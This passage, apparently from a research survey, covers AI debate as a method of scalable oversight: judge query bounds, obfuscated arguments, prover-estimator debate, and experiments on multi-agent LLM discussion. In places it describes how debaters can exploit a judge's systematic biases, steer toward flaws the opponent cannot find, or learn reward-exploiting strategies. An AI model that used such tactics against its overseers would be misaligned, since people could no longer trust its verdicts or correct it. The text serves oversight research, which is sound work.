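Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine this with the earlier result that debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE. They prove that

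PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE because the computer also receives a polynomial amount of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

A machine with 1,000 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps without repeating itself. In each round, Alice states the contents of the memory at the midpoint of the disputed part of the run, and Bob chooses which half to dispute next, as in the debate about counting primes. After 1,000 rounds they have reached a single step, and the transcript is about a million bits long. An ordinary judge would have to follow Bob's choices through the transcript to find the memory contents before and after that step. Even if this took a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, with cross-examination the judge would need to read only 33 bits.

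The proof in the other direction starts with a judge who reads about c·log₂(n) bits, for some constant c. The judge can use each bit to choose between two places to read next, so across all possible debates the judge reads from at most nᶜ places. A table of polynomial length can list the judge's rule, and this table serves as the advice.

The transcript can also be cut to polynomial length by dropping every round that the judge never reads. Later messages may respond to the dropped ones, so the honest debater imagines that the opponent wrote 0 in each dropped round and continues from there. This works because the honest strategy wins against any reply, including an imagined one. In general, a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs a debate of more than 2^ℓ rounds.

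### Why the judge cannot read much less

If f depends on every bit of its input, the judge must be able to reach each of them in some debate. A judge who makes ℓ reads has at most 2^ℓ − 1 possible places to look across all debates, so ℓ must be greater than log₂(n). The judge reads only some of the n bits in any one debate, so someone has to point to the bit that matters, and naming one of n positions takes about log₂(n) bits.

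For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits and a circuit of n³ gates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound is 63 queries. They write that around 20 are enough for an input of this size however complex the problem is, which is too optimistic because 20 is the lower bound. A judge reads very little in either case, but the O(log n) in the theorem hides a constant factor that grows with the exponent in the circuit size.

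They also show that it would be hard to prove a much higher lower bound. If a function needs at least log₂(n) + 6 reads, the cross-examination bound implies that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound they cite for an explicit function is about 5n gates, so proving that any explicit function needs log₂(n) + 6 reads would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

Picking places at random saves the judge few reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 reads if f depends on every input bit. For each position i, they take two inputs that differ only in bit i and have different answers. They construct one transcript that fits both, with Alice arguing as if the first input were real and Bob as if the second were. The judge can tell who is right only by reading bit i. A judge who makes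 fewer than log₂(n) − 3 reads is unlikely to read that bit, and so often has to guess.

An older result seems to contradict this. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter with time to hear only a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, a judge who flips on the order of log n coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate. The judge is always right when the true answer is yes, and wrong at most half the time when it is no. Twenty independent checks reduce that error to about one in a million while keeping the number of bits constant.

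Both results are correct because they count different bits. Condon and colleagues' judge can read the input without it counting toward the total, while debate query complexity counts every input bit the judge reads. Their measure suits a short question with a long debate, while debate query complexity is better for a question about a large body of code or data. Condon and colleagues' debaters also write in an error-correcting code, which spreads each statement over many positions so that a random check is likely to catch a false one. Because of this encoding, a person would need a computer to make sense of the bits.

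### What the debaters and the judge must be able to do

Even when the judge reads only a few bits, the debaters may have to do a great deal of work. In a cross-examination about a computation of 2⁴⁰ gates, Alice has to write 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes, and Bob has to find the gate where her error starts. The PSPACE debate has a much shorter transcript, but Alice has to know what the machine's memory contains after 2⁹⁹⁹ steps, which no physical computer could calculate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computation, and leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds when the debaters' computation is limited.

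A count of 43 bits is also a poor estimate of how long a human judge would take. Ordinary text takes about eight bits per character, so 43 bits is little more than five characters. The count applies to a judge who already knows the circuit and can go straight to any gate. Nobody has a circuit for how a person reaches a verdict, so Alice cannot write one out for Bob to cross-examine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, such as large language models, among their open problems.

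The assumptions differ from those of Aaronson's theorem in almost every respect:

| | Aaronson's standard protocol | Cross-examination of a circuit with s gates |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Both agents report their real estimates | The debater with the true answer plays well; the other may write anything |
| Shared from the start | A common prior and each other's knowledge partitions | The function, its circuit and the judge's rule; no prior |
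| Evidence | Each agent may have its own | Both debaters see the entire input |
| Computation by the speakers | Unlimited | Enough to evaluate all s gates and find an error |
| The judge's task | Copy down the last number | Check one gate without error |
| Cost | At most 1/(δε²) messages | At most log₂(s) + 3 bits read, from a transcript of about s bits |
| Result | Estimates within ε of each other, except with probability δ | The correct answer for every input |

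Aaronson's bound does not grow with the amount of evidence, but the number of bits a debate judge must read grows at least as fast as log₂(n). The bounds differ because the judge must reach the correct answer, which is a stronger result than agreement. Two agents who each see one bit of an exclusive-or can agree on a probability of 1/2 without any messages, but a judge who must always be right has to be able to read any bit that could change the answer.

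The row on evidence may be the most restrictive in practice, because private evidence would weaken the opponent in a debate. Suppose only Alice has seen a file of n bits, and she lies about one of them. The judge can open the file, but Bob can't tell the judge where to look. If the judge reads k bits at random, the chance of finding the lie is k/n, so the judge has to read 90% of the file to catch it 90% of the time. An opponent who had seen the file could name the position in log₂(n) bits.

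A correct verdict may not be all that matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce the right verdict from accurate statements and still let the debaters choose what else they convey. A judge who read only 43 bits would be hard to influence through that choice. But the bound does not stop a judge from reading more, and a person may need the context to understand the disputed step.

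### When the judge makes mistakes

The debate theorem also requires the judge to check the disputed gate correctly every time. Random errors are not a serious problem, because each verdict depends on only one check. A judge who errs in 1% of checks gives a wrong verdict in at most about 1% of debates, however many gates there are, and repeating the check lowers that rate.

Systematic errors are much worse, because the debaters choose what the judge looks at. Suppose the judge consistently misjudges one gate in a million. A computation of 2⁴⁰ gates contains about 1.1 million such gates. If Alice is honest, Bob can win by naming any correct gate that the judge will wrongly call false. Repeating the check does not help, since the judge makes the same error each time. In an agreement protocol, an honest speaker would have no reason to look for mistakes the judge tends to make.

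Debaters in training don't know the judge's rule in advance and must learn it from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In each round, the debaters receive a new question. One debater, the Proposer, answers it, and the other, the Responder, argues against that answer. Both then see the judge's verdict but not the true answer. The debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be using.

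Lechner and colleagues count the rounds in which the Proposer's answer is wrong. They define the *debate learning dimension*, d, as the smallest limit on this number that cooperating, deterministic debaters can guarantee when every verdict is correct. This dimension does not limit how many bits the judge must read. It also does not limit how many verdicts the judge must supply, because the d mistakes could be spread over any number of rounds.

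For some sets of rules, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of k·d mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. With d = 10 and k = 100, the lower bound is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, 100 wrong labels and a comparable dimension of 10 would lead to about 140 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

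The same paper questions whether debaters should be opponents while they learn. In one example, the Proposer answers a single yes-or-no question and gives one of two possible arguments. With the right argument, the judge always reaches the true answer. With the wrong one, the judge accepts whatever the Responder says. If the Responder always echoes the Proposer, a Proposer that gives the wrong answer with the wrong argument wins every round. The Proposer starts with this combination a quarter of the time and then never learns, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

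An echoing Responder is optimal by the standard that Lechner and colleagues criticise, which is based only on the Responder's losses in the worst case. In that case the Proposer has an argument that nobody can refute, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. Training on actual wins already gives the Responder some incentive to avoid such losses, because a Responder that objects wins debates that an echoing one loses.

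In another example, Lechner and colleagues find that opposing debaters can still be wrong half the time under the improved standard, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. One question has an unknown answer that any verdict on it reveals. The answer to every other question is known to be "no", but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will persuade the judge, and even the best Proposer can lose half of these debates. The standard scores a Proposer by its worst case, so one that always answers the unknown question at random also counts as optimal. But a Proposer doesn't have to do this. It could remember the first verdict on that question and make at most one mistake, even against a determined opponent. The example is therefore a stronger objection to worst-case scoring than to opposition between debaters.

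## Prover-estimator debate between agents with limited computation

In cross-examination, Bob wins by naming the step where Alice's error begins, which he can always find if he has unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

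Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can run a quick test which shows that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no published method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of them does. Bob cannot always tell which one, because if he could, the debate would reach a factor after about 1,000 such splits and he would have factored x. If he guesses, he almost certainly ends at a number that does not divide x, and the judge decides for Alice.

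Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, because Bob can explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about debates between people on physics problems. The dishonest debater would pick a subclaim that was probably true if the dishonest answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong, assume it, and repeat. After ten steps towards a wrong answer, about five of the assumptions would be false, possibly without either debater knowing which. Honest arguments could look much the same. One honest argument had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

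### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by applying cross-examination to an argument that Alice has written out in full, in steps a person could check. Bob redoes every step to find a false one. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

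However, the full argument may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned shortcuts which people cannot follow directly. Suppose Alice's reasoning uses 1,000 shortcuts, and each would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. If Bob can tell which shortcut gave a false result, Alice can list the shortcuts and expand only the one he disputes, for a total of 2,000 steps. If he can't, he has to ask her to expand all of them, which takes the full million steps.

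The same post suggests that Bob could challenge Alice with a similar subproblem that he has constructed from a known answer. In the example with primes, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask her for the factors. This helps with some problems but not others.

### How the debate proceeds

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is, and Alice, the prover, has to show where he is wrong, so Bob never has to find the flaw himself. This section follows the corrected version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

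1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one affects the others. Together these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
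4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice declared, she earns an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. After d splits, Alice makes a last declaration and a person judges the remaining subclaim. The verdict, 1 or 0, takes the place of Bob's new probability.

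Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow each round by a factor of ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. They reach 1 at the human judgement, so the payoff in step 1 is 1/ρ^(d+1). Before the final judgement, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so Alice cannot adapt the evidence to the path the debate took.

### An example with two splits

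Suppose Alice claims that a drug works. The parties accept the claim if at least three of four studies are sound, and they count a study as sound if it passes at least three of its four checks. A person can judge a single check. Here q = 4, d = 2 and ρ = 2, so the stakes are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

First, let the drug work and let all sixteen checks hold. If Bob honestly says 100% throughout, Alice earns the first payment, 0.125, and nothing else. Suppose he instead gives the drug a 20% chance. To stay consistent, he must then see an 80% chance that at least two studies are unsound. He can keep his error on each study as small as possible by saying that exactly two are unsound and that any two are equally likely, which gives each study 60%. In the same way, he can defend 60% for a study by giving each of its checks 80%. Alice says "too low" every time, and her average earnings are as follows:

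| When Bob starts telling the truth | First payment | Drug against studies | Study against checks | Check against human judgement | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| When he rates the studies | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| When he rates the checks | 0.025 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Never | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

Bob's lie costs him 0.1 whenever he abandons it. His error halves with each split, but the stakes double.

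Now suppose the drug does not work and Alice says it does. Two of the studies are unsound and each of those fails two checks, but neither debater can tell which studies are unsound or which checks fail. Bob knows only that the conclusion is false, so he says 0% for the drug, 50% for each study and 75% for each check. These numbers are consistent, so Alice earns nothing before the last round. In the last round, the check holds three times in four. If she says "too low", she wins 0.25 when it holds and loses 0.75 when it fails, which averages 0. Saying "too high" also averages 0. Lying therefore earns her nothing on average, while honesty earns at least 0.125, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

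### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the true answer, whether yes or no, has an argument that people could check step by step given enough time. There must also be a way to split the argument into subclaims, all of which Alice can answer correctly. This split must be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability he implies for the main claim is within ρε of the truth.

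If both conditions hold, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If Alice is right on only a fraction a of questions, some Bob can keep her average to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Training that reaches an equilibrium therefore makes Alice answer correctly on all but a small fraction of questions. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice.

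Bob's strategy needs a circuit of size on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate may consult Alice's own strategy. To be useful, η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), so this size grows like ρ^(2d). The full tree of subclaims grows like q^d. For deep trees, the bound therefore improves on searching the whole tree only if ρ² is less than q. In the drug example both are 4, so it promises no saving at any depth. With nine subclaims that are all true and a simple majority needed, ρ is 1.8 and ρ² is 3.24. A deep enough tree then gives a saving, but the factor 2^(3q) alone is 134 million.

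The proof builds Bob's strategy from equal probabilities for every combination of answers. If Alice has a test that can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth on average, the construction shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. After a limited number of shifts, she has no such test left. Each shift requires the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure in practice. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it some other way.

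In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to play both roles on reading comprehension questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. This result is a warning about training but only weak evidence about the protocol, because Guan and Hou trained the estimator for accuracy instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward, and a model that small may not have been able to answer its own subclaims.

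Each debate uses one human judgement, but a single payoff is weak evidence of who was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. If Bob picked subclaims uniformly at random in an ordinary recursive debate, training could need q^d debates. With q = 99 subclaims per split, ρ = 4 and d = 3 splits, the totals are 64 debates and 970,299 debates respectively.

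### Why the argument must be stable

In a variant of the drug example, all four studies must be sound and each must pass all four checks. A single failure now overturns the conclusion, which raises ρ from 2 to 4. The drug works and the stakes stay the same, but Bob says it has no chance of working. He can defend this by saying that exactly one study is unsound, which gives each study a 75% chance of being sound, and he can defend that 75% by giving each check about a 94% chance of passing. Honest Alice now earns only 0.0625, half of what she would earn if Bob told the truth, so Bob does better by lying.

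An honest Bob would give the same numbers if the drug did not work and one failed check was hidden among the sixteen. A judge who looks at one check would find that it holds every time if the drug works and 15 times out of 16 if it doesn't. With 100 parts at each level instead of four, the check would hold 9,999 times out of 10,000 when the drug doesn't work. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases with little computation, so it sides with Bob in both. Instability can therefore lead the protocol to reject a true claim but not to accept a false one.

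The first version of the paper defined stability too generously. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and joined as authors for the corrected version. Suppose a claim is true if at least three of four studies are sound, and Bob gives each study a 90% chance of being sound. The claim has a 95% chance of being true if the studies are independent, so the errors seem to shrink, but only an 80% chance if Bob says the studies fail in pairs. The original definition limited Bob's error on each study *given* the results of the earlier ones, which excluded this kind of linked doubt. The corrected definition limits only his overall error on each study.

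Mathematical proofs are unstable because every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence.

### Objections on the Alignment Forum

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, and that the paper's title was misleading. A judge can always avoid being fooled if it rejects every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original problem was how to accept long honest arguments without also accepting obfuscated ones. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the 2020 examples. Irving agreed that the practical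 question remained open and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau replied that the protocol's value would depend on how expensive it is to train with.

The stability condition supports Barnes's point. When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes named arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. An expert may also be right for reasons that do not break down into independent pieces of evidence.

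A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. In the drug example, if Alice knows which checks fail, she can lead the debate to one of them, say that Bob's 75% is too high, and earn 0.75, which is six times what an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob.

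Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, for example against claims that sound negative. Alice could steer towards such claims, so that Bob must contradict either the judge or himself. Irving called this a big issue. If people are biased in this way, even judging every branch of the argument would give a wrong answer, and so would a protocol that only speeds up that process. Irving hoped that other protocols could resist some kinds of bias.

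### Checking a random subclaim

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems without asking Bob for estimates. Alice splits the claim and states which subclaims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those statements. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat these steps on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

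Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false, so checking one at random finds a false one about a quarter of the time, and ρ is about 4. If she says that only 50 do, one false statement could change the result. Bob then wins without reading a paper by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

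At each split of a false claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so a debate with d splits catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. On the order of ρ^d human judgements are therefore enough, regardless of the number of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three splits, 147 debates catch a false claim at least 90% of the time.

Li and colleagues call the protocol *instance-optimal* because they prove a matching lower bound for each particular tree of subclaims, not just the hardest ones. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 90% needs at least 0.8ρ^d questions, or 52 in this case. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgement is a black box. The bound counts every question whose answer Bob needs, whether a person answers it or Bob predicts the answer. Doubly-efficient debate needs only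 one answer from a person, but Bob may have to predict all 970,299.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | The full argument | Subclaims along one path | Subclaims and answers along one path |
| What Bob must do | Find a false step | Give probabilities that Alice cannot beat | Measure sensitivity and pick at random |
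| Human judgements | A constant number | One per debate, about ρ^d debates | One per debate, about ρ^d debates |
| Stable argument needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | Correct on every question | Correct on most questions, if training reaches equilibrium | High probability of a correct result on every question, after enough debates |

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs to fit his strategy to Alice's. He also does not need her abilities, because an ordinary program could do his calculation and make the random pick. The protocol may therefore not need a second debater.

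Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Their protocols use a single model and work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. If errors in 1% of the answers would not change the result, on the order of 100 questions are enough against a cheating model with limited computation. This condition is closely related to stability, so a protocol without Bob still needs robust arguments.

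### Compared with exchanging estimates

In prover-estimator debate, as in Aaronson's protocol, agents with limited computation send probabilities. Aaronson's protocol relies on sincerity and a common prior to ensure that neither agent can predict the direction in which the other will next disagree. Prover-estimator debate instead rewards Alice, the prover, for every such prediction that comes true, so Bob, the estimator, loses reward unless his probabilities are unpredictable to her. Bob need not believe his probabilities, and the two need not share a prior. The probabilities only have to pass the tests Alice can compute, which is similar to requiring calibration.

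In exchange, the debaters must have nearly the same knowledge. In Aaronson's protocol, Alice can hold ten thousand facts that Bob has never seen, because her honest estimate conveys what matters. A prover with such private facts could exploit Bob's ignorance, as in the example where she knows which checks fail. Bob therefore needs access to her evidence, or to a copy of her that has it.

Exclusive-or is hard for both methods. Agents who exchange estimates of its value can stay at 1/2 forever. In a debate, one wrong input reverses the result, so ρ equals q and ρ^d equals the number of final questions. If an argument has 1,024 lines that may each flip the sign of the result, and it is split in half ten times, the stability-based protocols need on the order of 1,024 judgements. Bob can lead the judge to the false line in ten rounds if he has checked every line himself, but if he cannot find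 it, the structure of the argument does not help him.

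## Experiments on how fast language-model debaters converge and whether judges gain

Researchers who test language models use "debate" for two designs. In a *discussion*, which resembles Aaronson's protocol, several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own, usually before a final vote. A *judged debate* follows Irving and colleagues' proposal, and the experimenter often assigns the debaters opposite sides.

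### Discussion compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked whether discussion adds anything to a plain vote. Five copies of one small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The copies then read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds, and the most common final answer counted. The average accuracies were as follows:

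| Model | One copy alone | Vote without discussion | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Both models were most accurate when they voted without discussion, and accuracy fell as discussion went on. The largest loss was in arithmetic, where five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% by voting, 76% after two rounds of discussion and 67% after five. A single copy scored 81%. Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks, and voting and discussion scored nearly the same.

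To explain this, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 60%. An agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. On average three of the five answers are right, which makes the counts 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 60%. The probability rises to 70% if four answers are right and falls to 50% if two are.

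The belief in the right answer is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. All five agents read the same five answers, so their beliefs move together, to 70% or to 50% depending on chance. They come to agree without becoming more accurate on average. This also explains why a vote works better before the discussion. Independent errors tend to cancel in a vote, but the agents' errors are no longer independent once they have read one another's answers.

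The model assumes that agents respond only to the number of votes for each answer and ignore the reasons, so the theorem cannot show that reasons are useless. The evidence for that claim is that the copies' average individual accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

### Why Aaronson's agents gain from talking

Estimates in Aaronson's protocol are also martingales, yet his agents become more accurate on average. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Aaronson's martingale is the estimated probability that a claim is true, as predicted by someone who does not know whether it is, while Choi and colleagues' is the belief in the *correct* answer, which only someone who knows the answer can track.

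For Aaronson's agents, the belief in the correct answer tends to rise. Consider all the states in which an agent's estimate is e. The claim is true in a fraction e of them, where the agent's belief in the correct answer is e, and false in the rest, where it is 1 − e. The average is e² + (1 − e)², or 1 − 2e + 2e². Averaging over all states gives

average belief in the correct answer = 1 − 2μ + 2S,

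where μ is the prior probability of the claim and S is the average squared estimate from Aaronson's proof. Each message that changes an estimate raises S, and so raises the average belief in the correct answer by twice as much.

The two doctors each have a 90% accurate test for a condition that half of people have. Either doctor alone gives the correct diagnosis an average probability of 82%. After they share their results, the average rises to 89%. If both had read the same test result, it would stay at 82%, because neither could tell the other anything new.

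Choi and colleagues' agents are like the doctors who share one test result. They are copies of one model with the same question, and their answers differ because of random sampling, which is not evidence about the question. An ideal Bayesian would ignore a copy's answer, but the modelled agents update on it in a random direction. The experiment leaves out the different evidence that makes conversations between Aaronson's agents informative, so it does not contradict his theorem.

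Real copies can also differ usefully because one may have found a valid argument that another missed. Choi and colleagues tested how much a preference for correct answers would help by letting any copy that reached the right answer keep it. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose to about 83%, but this rule requires knowing the answers in advance. Two practical substitutes, which favoured the previous round's majority, reached about 76%, no better than the vote without discussion.

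### Near-unanimity after one round

A panel of seven different models converged fastest. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Kimi-K2.6, whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct. Each model first judged alone. In each of three further rounds, it saw the other six models' verdicts from the previous round, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each.

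On the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow through every round, the panel changed as follows:

| | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Verdicts that changed since the last round | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Seven models thus reached almost complete agreement after sending one message each. By comparison, Aaronson's bound for two agents is 1,000 messages at ε = δ = 0.1. Accuracy rose by only two cases out of 291, which could easily be chance.

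The agreement also removed dissent, which had been a useful sign that a verdict might be wrong. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. In Shu's smaller test on mathematics problems, one round raised the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from 1 to 7 out of 141.

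An outside check loses its effect after the judges' discussion for the same reason. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and let the result replace one judge's vote. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. The check corrected two wrong majorities before the discussion and none afterwards, so a developer who wants both should run the check first.

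These 291 cases are easier than average because Shu had to drop a case whenever any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which happened far more often on contested code. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in most of these failures. With that judge excluded, unanimity still rose from 55% to 95% in one round, though again on only about half of the original cases.

### Second thoughts and copied verdicts

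Shu repeated the first round with less information to find out what caused the convergence. For 280 pieces of code, all the conditions can be compared:

| What each judge received before its second verdict | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| The peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
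| The peers' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Asking the judges to look again produced four-fifths of the rise, although they learned nothing about one another. An ideal Bayesian would not change its estimate just because it was asked to look again, but a model with limited computation might. A second attempt can catch a mistake in the first, or the new wording might push every model towards the same default answer. Shu's figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

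The peers mainly affected the direction of the changes. In the real discussion, 96% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had been shown, compared with 90% when the verdicts shown were random. Showing the real reasons along with the verdicts raised unanimity by about four percentage points over showing verdicts alone, and this small effect may come partly from the longer prompt. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection and cited the majority's verdict, without answering its own point about the code.

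The models differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. After seeing real peers, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26%. The seven models ranked in almost the same order with random peers. For a judge, agreement on such a panel is therefore evidence about which models are on it as well as about the code.

A prompt can also change how often models agree, even when their evidence stays the same. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a description of the agents' relationships to each agent's instructions. "Prior" in the title refers to this description, not a Bayesian prior. Three open-weight models (Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B) answered 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's.

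One description set how the agents should respond to each other's opinions. When it was fully negative, 34% of initial disagreements ended in consensus, and 67% of those consensuses were correct. When it was fully positive, 77% ended in consensus, and 58% of those were correct. Correct consensuses therefore rose from about 23% to 45% of initial disagreements and wrong ones from about 11% to 32%, so only about half of the additional consensuses were correct.

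Final accuracy for these open-weight models was higher with positive descriptions of the relationship than with negative ones. But the fully positive description did worse than the neutral baseline of no description in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered two teams, two sets of factual questions and three types of relationship. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out relationship descriptions when accuracy is the goal, unless a test on the task shows that they help.

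### Disagreement that changes no answers

More recent models can argue at length without changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions with no correct answer. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines' Inkling and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. For each reply, the model received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction, and reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now preferred.

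The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones, but they rarely changed their answers. In every configuration, a member ended with the option it started with in more than 92% of comparisons. In a further test, Qian secretly told one member to oppose the other's central point. The other member then changed its option 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions.

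Few individual verdicts changed in Shu's experiment either, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Shu found that 11.8% of verdicts changed, which is less than one per panel of seven on average. That was enough to make most panels unanimous because many had only one or two dissenters to begin with. Qian's models also tended to agree from the start, and they reported strong agreement with most of the messages they received when given no instruction on tone.

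Qian directly read the probabilities that the two open-weight models gave to each possible answer. The one large shift came after a model stated its own answer, before the discussion could have had much effect. Qwen3.8-27B's probability for the answer it had stated rose from 46% to 93%, and Inkling's rose from 78% to 99%. The probabilities barely moved after that. An agent in Aaronson's protocol learns nothing from its own announcement, but stating an answer seems to make these models more likely to repeat it.

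Models that conceded a point did sometimes change their answers. In one exchange, a member had not considered how people ordinarily read the survey question, and it changed its answer when the other pointed this out. Qian suggests giving members different information, tools or environments instead of relying on different models to disagree. The study did not test this, but Aaronson's theory would support it.

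### Discussions in which accuracy rose

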